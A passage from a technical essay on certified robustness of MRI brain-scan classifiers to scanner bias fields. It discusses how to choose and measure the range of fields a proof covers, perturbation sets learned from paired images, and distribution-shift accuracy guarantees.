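Measuring position from the centre avoids the problem. If u runs from −1 to 1, the same field is 1.1 − 0.1u², with one small varying coefficient. The extra layer that encodes the field works with any fixed set of patterns, so an experimenter could also use the patterns that explain most of the variation among measured fields. If the limits on each of the 16 coefficients contained 99% of its measured values, at least 84% of the measured fields would fall within all the limits, because each coefficient can exclude at most 1%. The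 96.6% figure would not apply to the new range, so the proofs would have to be run again.

A wider range raises coverage but usually lowers certified accuracy, so the best range is the one with the highest sum of the two. Suppose certified accuracy and coverage are 96% and 60% for a narrow range, 92% and 90% for a medium one, and 75% and 99% for a wide one. Subtracting 100% from each sum gives guarantees of 56%, 82% and 74%. The developer should choose the range on one set of scans and calculate the guarantee on another, because a range may look best on a small sample partly by luck.

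### The field already in the test image

Test images are not free of bias fields. If a test scan is f_old·u, where u is the anatomy, the same head on a new scanner would give

f_new·u = (f_new / f_old) · (f_old·u)

The proof covers the test scan multiplied by any field in a given range, so the ratio f_new/f_old must lie in that range, rather than f_new itself. If both scanners have the same strong field, the ratio is 1 everywhere and the proof easily covers the change. But if the gain falls from 1.1 to 0.9 across the head on the old scanner and rises from 0.9 to 1.1 on the new one, the ratio runs from 0.82 to 1.22. Two "20%" fields in opposite directions therefore need a range that covers roughly a "40%" field.

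Coverage therefore depends on the test set as well as the new scanner. The best way to measure it would be to scan the same people on both the old and new scanners. If each scanner had different people, the experimenter could align the heads and compare many pairs of old and new fields, though differences in head size would add some error.

### What measurements exist

Published measurements describe how bias fields differ between field strengths, but coverage can't be calculated from them. *Quantitative Evaluation of Intensity Inhomogeneity Correction Methods for Structural MR Brain Images* describes a very smooth field at 1.5 T and more localised unevenness at 3 T and 7 T, especially in the outer and central parts of the brain, with substantially larger variations at 7 T than at 3 T. A cubic polynomial should therefore fit worst at 7 T.

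*A robust method to estimate the intracranial volume across MRI field strengths* compared the brightness of fluid in the ventricles, near the centre of the brain, with that of fluid in the cisterns, near its base. In ten scans, the ventricular fluid was brighter by an average of 16 ± 60% at 1.5 T and 32 ± 54% at 3 T. These figures are too imprecise to set limits for a proof, because the spread is larger than either average. The fluid's motion can also change its brightness, even without a bias field.

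MRIQC, a widely used program for checking scan quality, could provide much more data. It reports the median of the bias field that N4 estimates for each scan, as *Reliability of electric field simulations in different age groups* describes. *Crowdsourced MRI quality metrics and expert quality annotations* presents a database of such metrics from MRIQC users. But the median doesn't describe the field's shape. A flat field with a gain of 1 has the same median as a field that rises steadily from 0.9 to 1.1. Another MRIQC metric, the joint variation of grey and white matter brightness, rises with strong bias fields but also with heavy head motion.

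Even for these simple metrics, *Development of reference Image Quality Metrics for quantitative MRI research using MRIQC* found no standard reference ranges. It began developing some from 100 scans, but the six raters unanimously rated only 19 of them good. No one seems to have measured the coverage of a bias-field proof. The scans needed to do so already exist, but it would require keeping the whole estimated field instead of its median.

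### Objections

Critics can fairly object that the range in existing proofs is chosen for mathematical convenience. Henriksen and Lomuscio cite no scanner measurements to support their limits. Measuring coverage would answer the objection, because a range that suits the verifier but not real scanners would have low coverage and a weak guarantee.

The problem is more serious if the altered image no longer shows the disease. If a lesion has a brightness of 0.80, the tissue around it 0.75 and the gain is 1.4, the clipping step in the proof sets both to 1 and the lesion vanishes, but a proof would still require the classifier to answer "tumour". Disease that appears as a smooth change in brightness causes problems even without clipping. If a patient's scan equals a healthy scan multiplied by a field in the range, no classifier can be proved correct on both across that range.

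According to *MRI Segmentation of the Human Brain*, trained readers can cope with 10–30% inhomogeneity, so the range a proof covers should stay within that level, though the limit may be lower for a faint lesion than for a large tumour. Radiologists could read the most distorted images in a proposed range before the developer sets it. DiSanto and Khodapanah Aghdam similarly suggest that experts examine the counterexamples.

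N4 might also make the guarantee unnecessary by removing the field first, most plausibly at 1.5 T and 3 T. *Deep learning based correction of RF field induced inhomogeneities* (Harrevelt, Meliado and colleagues, 2023) found that neural networks corrected the field in prostate scans better than N4 at 7 T but only about as well at 3 T. *Quantitative Evaluation of Intensity Inhomogeneity Correction Methods for Structural MR Brain Images* reports that every correction method it tested was substantially less effective on the 7 T field. *Robust T1-Weighted Structural Brain Imaging and Morphometry at 7T Using MP2RAGE* states that standard algorithms do not correct the large variations at 7 T well, and that the remaining unevenness could mislead a diagnosis.

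N4's results also depend on its settings. Luu and colleagues tuned it separately for different types of brain MRI, with extra smoothing for one type and a brain mask for another. *Local brain volume reductions in patients with non-lesional epilepsy on 7T MRI* had to run N4 separately because of severe inhomogeneities, and switched off the correction built into its analysis software.

An experimenter can measure how much of a bias field N4 misses by multiplying a raw scan by a known field, running N4 on the scan with and without that field, and dividing one result by the other to cancel out the anatomy. If the remaining field is tiny, a proof covering a narrow range of fields is enough, and certified training may be unnecessary, as it was over Henriksen and Lomuscio's narrowest range.

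Finally, the networks in these proofs may be too small to represent clinical ones, as DiSanto and Khodapanah Aghdam acknowledge about their own. A proof for a small network provides no guarantee for a larger one, even if both were trained on the same scans. Input size is a greater obstacle than the number of weights. Henriksen and Lomuscio's brain network had 17 million weights, but its input was a single small slice rather than a three-dimensional scan with millions of voxels.

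### Learning the range from paired images

A polynomial cannot describe a change of scanner that alters contrast, noise and sharpness together. Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning*, proposed learning the perturbation set from pairs of images, each consisting of an original and an altered version. They train a generator g that takes the original x and a short list of numbers z and produces an altered image. The perturbation set is then

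S(x) = { g(z, x) : ‖z‖ ≤ r }

where r limits the size of z. To check the set, they take real pairs that the generator has not seen and find the image in S(x) closest to the real altered version. This is similar to measuring coverage, except that it allows a small error.

The generator's average error was 0.005 for photographs with 12 kinds of simulated blur, weather and digital damage, and 0.006 for real scenes photographed under 25 lighting conditions. If these are mean squared errors on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, a typical pixel is off by about 0.07. A mild bias field with a gain of 1.1 changes a mid-grey pixel by only 0.05, so a generator with this much error could leave it out entirely.

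Training on the learned set improved robustness. Wong and Kolter searched the widest set of damaged photographs for examples that caused errors. A network trained on examples from such searches kept 55.6% accuracy, compared with 17.8% for one trained directly on the damaged photographs. These figures are upper bounds on worst-case accuracy, but the team also used randomised smoothing to obtain guarantees.

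Volunteers scanned on several machines would provide suitable pairs for MRI. But existing collections contain few people and few scanners, so the generator might learn only the differences between those machines. Its coverage would need testing on scanners that were not used for its training pairs.

Verifying a classifier over a learned set is difficult because the generator is a large network. Hanspal and Lomuscio (2023), in *Efficient Verification of Neural Networks against LVM-based Specifications*, tested a face classifier on changes between an image and its mirrored version. With a deep generator in front of the classifier, the verifier proved none of 100 cases and left 58 undecided. They then defined the set among the classifier's internal features, using an extra layer that the verifier can run backwards, so it had to analyse only this layer and the classifier's last few layers. It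 proved 88 to 99 of the 100 cases, depending on where they attached the layer, and left none undecided. The average proof took less than three seconds.

The weakness of this shortcut is that the classifier's early layers help define the set the proof covers. Hanspal and Lomuscio acknowledge that they cannot guarantee that such a set contains every intended change. When they converted the counterexamples for faces back into images, only 34% were still misclassified, although a short search nearby found a valid counterexample in every case. They did not test medical images.

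In *VeriFlow*, Abu Zaid, Neider and Yalçıner (2024) offer a way to choose in advance what share of the data a proof covers. They train an invertible network to model the data distribution, and design it so that a verifier can work on the region that contains the chosen share of the modelled data. Their example uses handwritten digits. Applied to the coefficients of measured bias fields, the method could define a range that contains 90% of them. The 90% figure would be correct only if the model were accurate, so it would still need to be checked against fields from other scanners.

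### Guarantees on average accuracy

Kumar, Goldstein and colleagues (2022), in *Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts*, avoid a fixed range altogether. They limit the average size of the change across all images, so a few images may change a great deal if most change little. The measure is the Wasserstein distance d, the smallest average change that turns the old collection of images into the new one. Before classifying each image, the program applies a random change of the same kind. If the settings of this random change are Gaussian with standard deviation σ, then

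fall in accuracy ≤ erf( d / (2√2·σ) )

where erf is the error function, which rises from 0 towards 1. Each image needs only one random copy, instead of the thousand or more used in ordinary randomised smoothing, because the guarantee is about overall accuracy and not about any one patient's result. It also works for a network of any size.

The theorem requires that two changes in a row add up to a single change of the same kind, as they do for bias fields like TorchIO's. Suppose new scans differ from the old ones on average by a left-to-right "20%" field (a coefficient of about 0.10). The guarantee for fields with 20 coefficients is then as follows.

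| σ of the random field | Largest possible fall in accuracy | Typical change in gain at a corner of the volume |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 38 points | factor of 1.6 |
| 0.2 | 20 points | factor of 2.4 |
| 0.5 | 8 points | factor of 9.4 |

A useful guarantee therefore requires distorting every scan far more than most scanners do, and the classifier has to stay accurate on the distorted scans. Using fewer coefficients would help, because the same σ would distort the scans less.

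On CIFAR-10 photographs, Kumar and colleagues obtained a certified accuracy of 87.1% for colour-balance changes of any size when the program kept one randomly chosen colour channel of each photograph. This is presumably because the program rescales each image by its maximum, which cancels any change in the brightness of a single channel but not an uneven bias field.

The guarantee still applies only to the kind of change the experimenter has modelled. The framework treats two images as infinitely far apart if no permitted change turns one into the other, or if their labels differ. If the only permitted changes were bias fields, a hospital with older patients or different tissue contrast would therefore be infinitely far from the training hospital, and the theorem would give no guarantee there.
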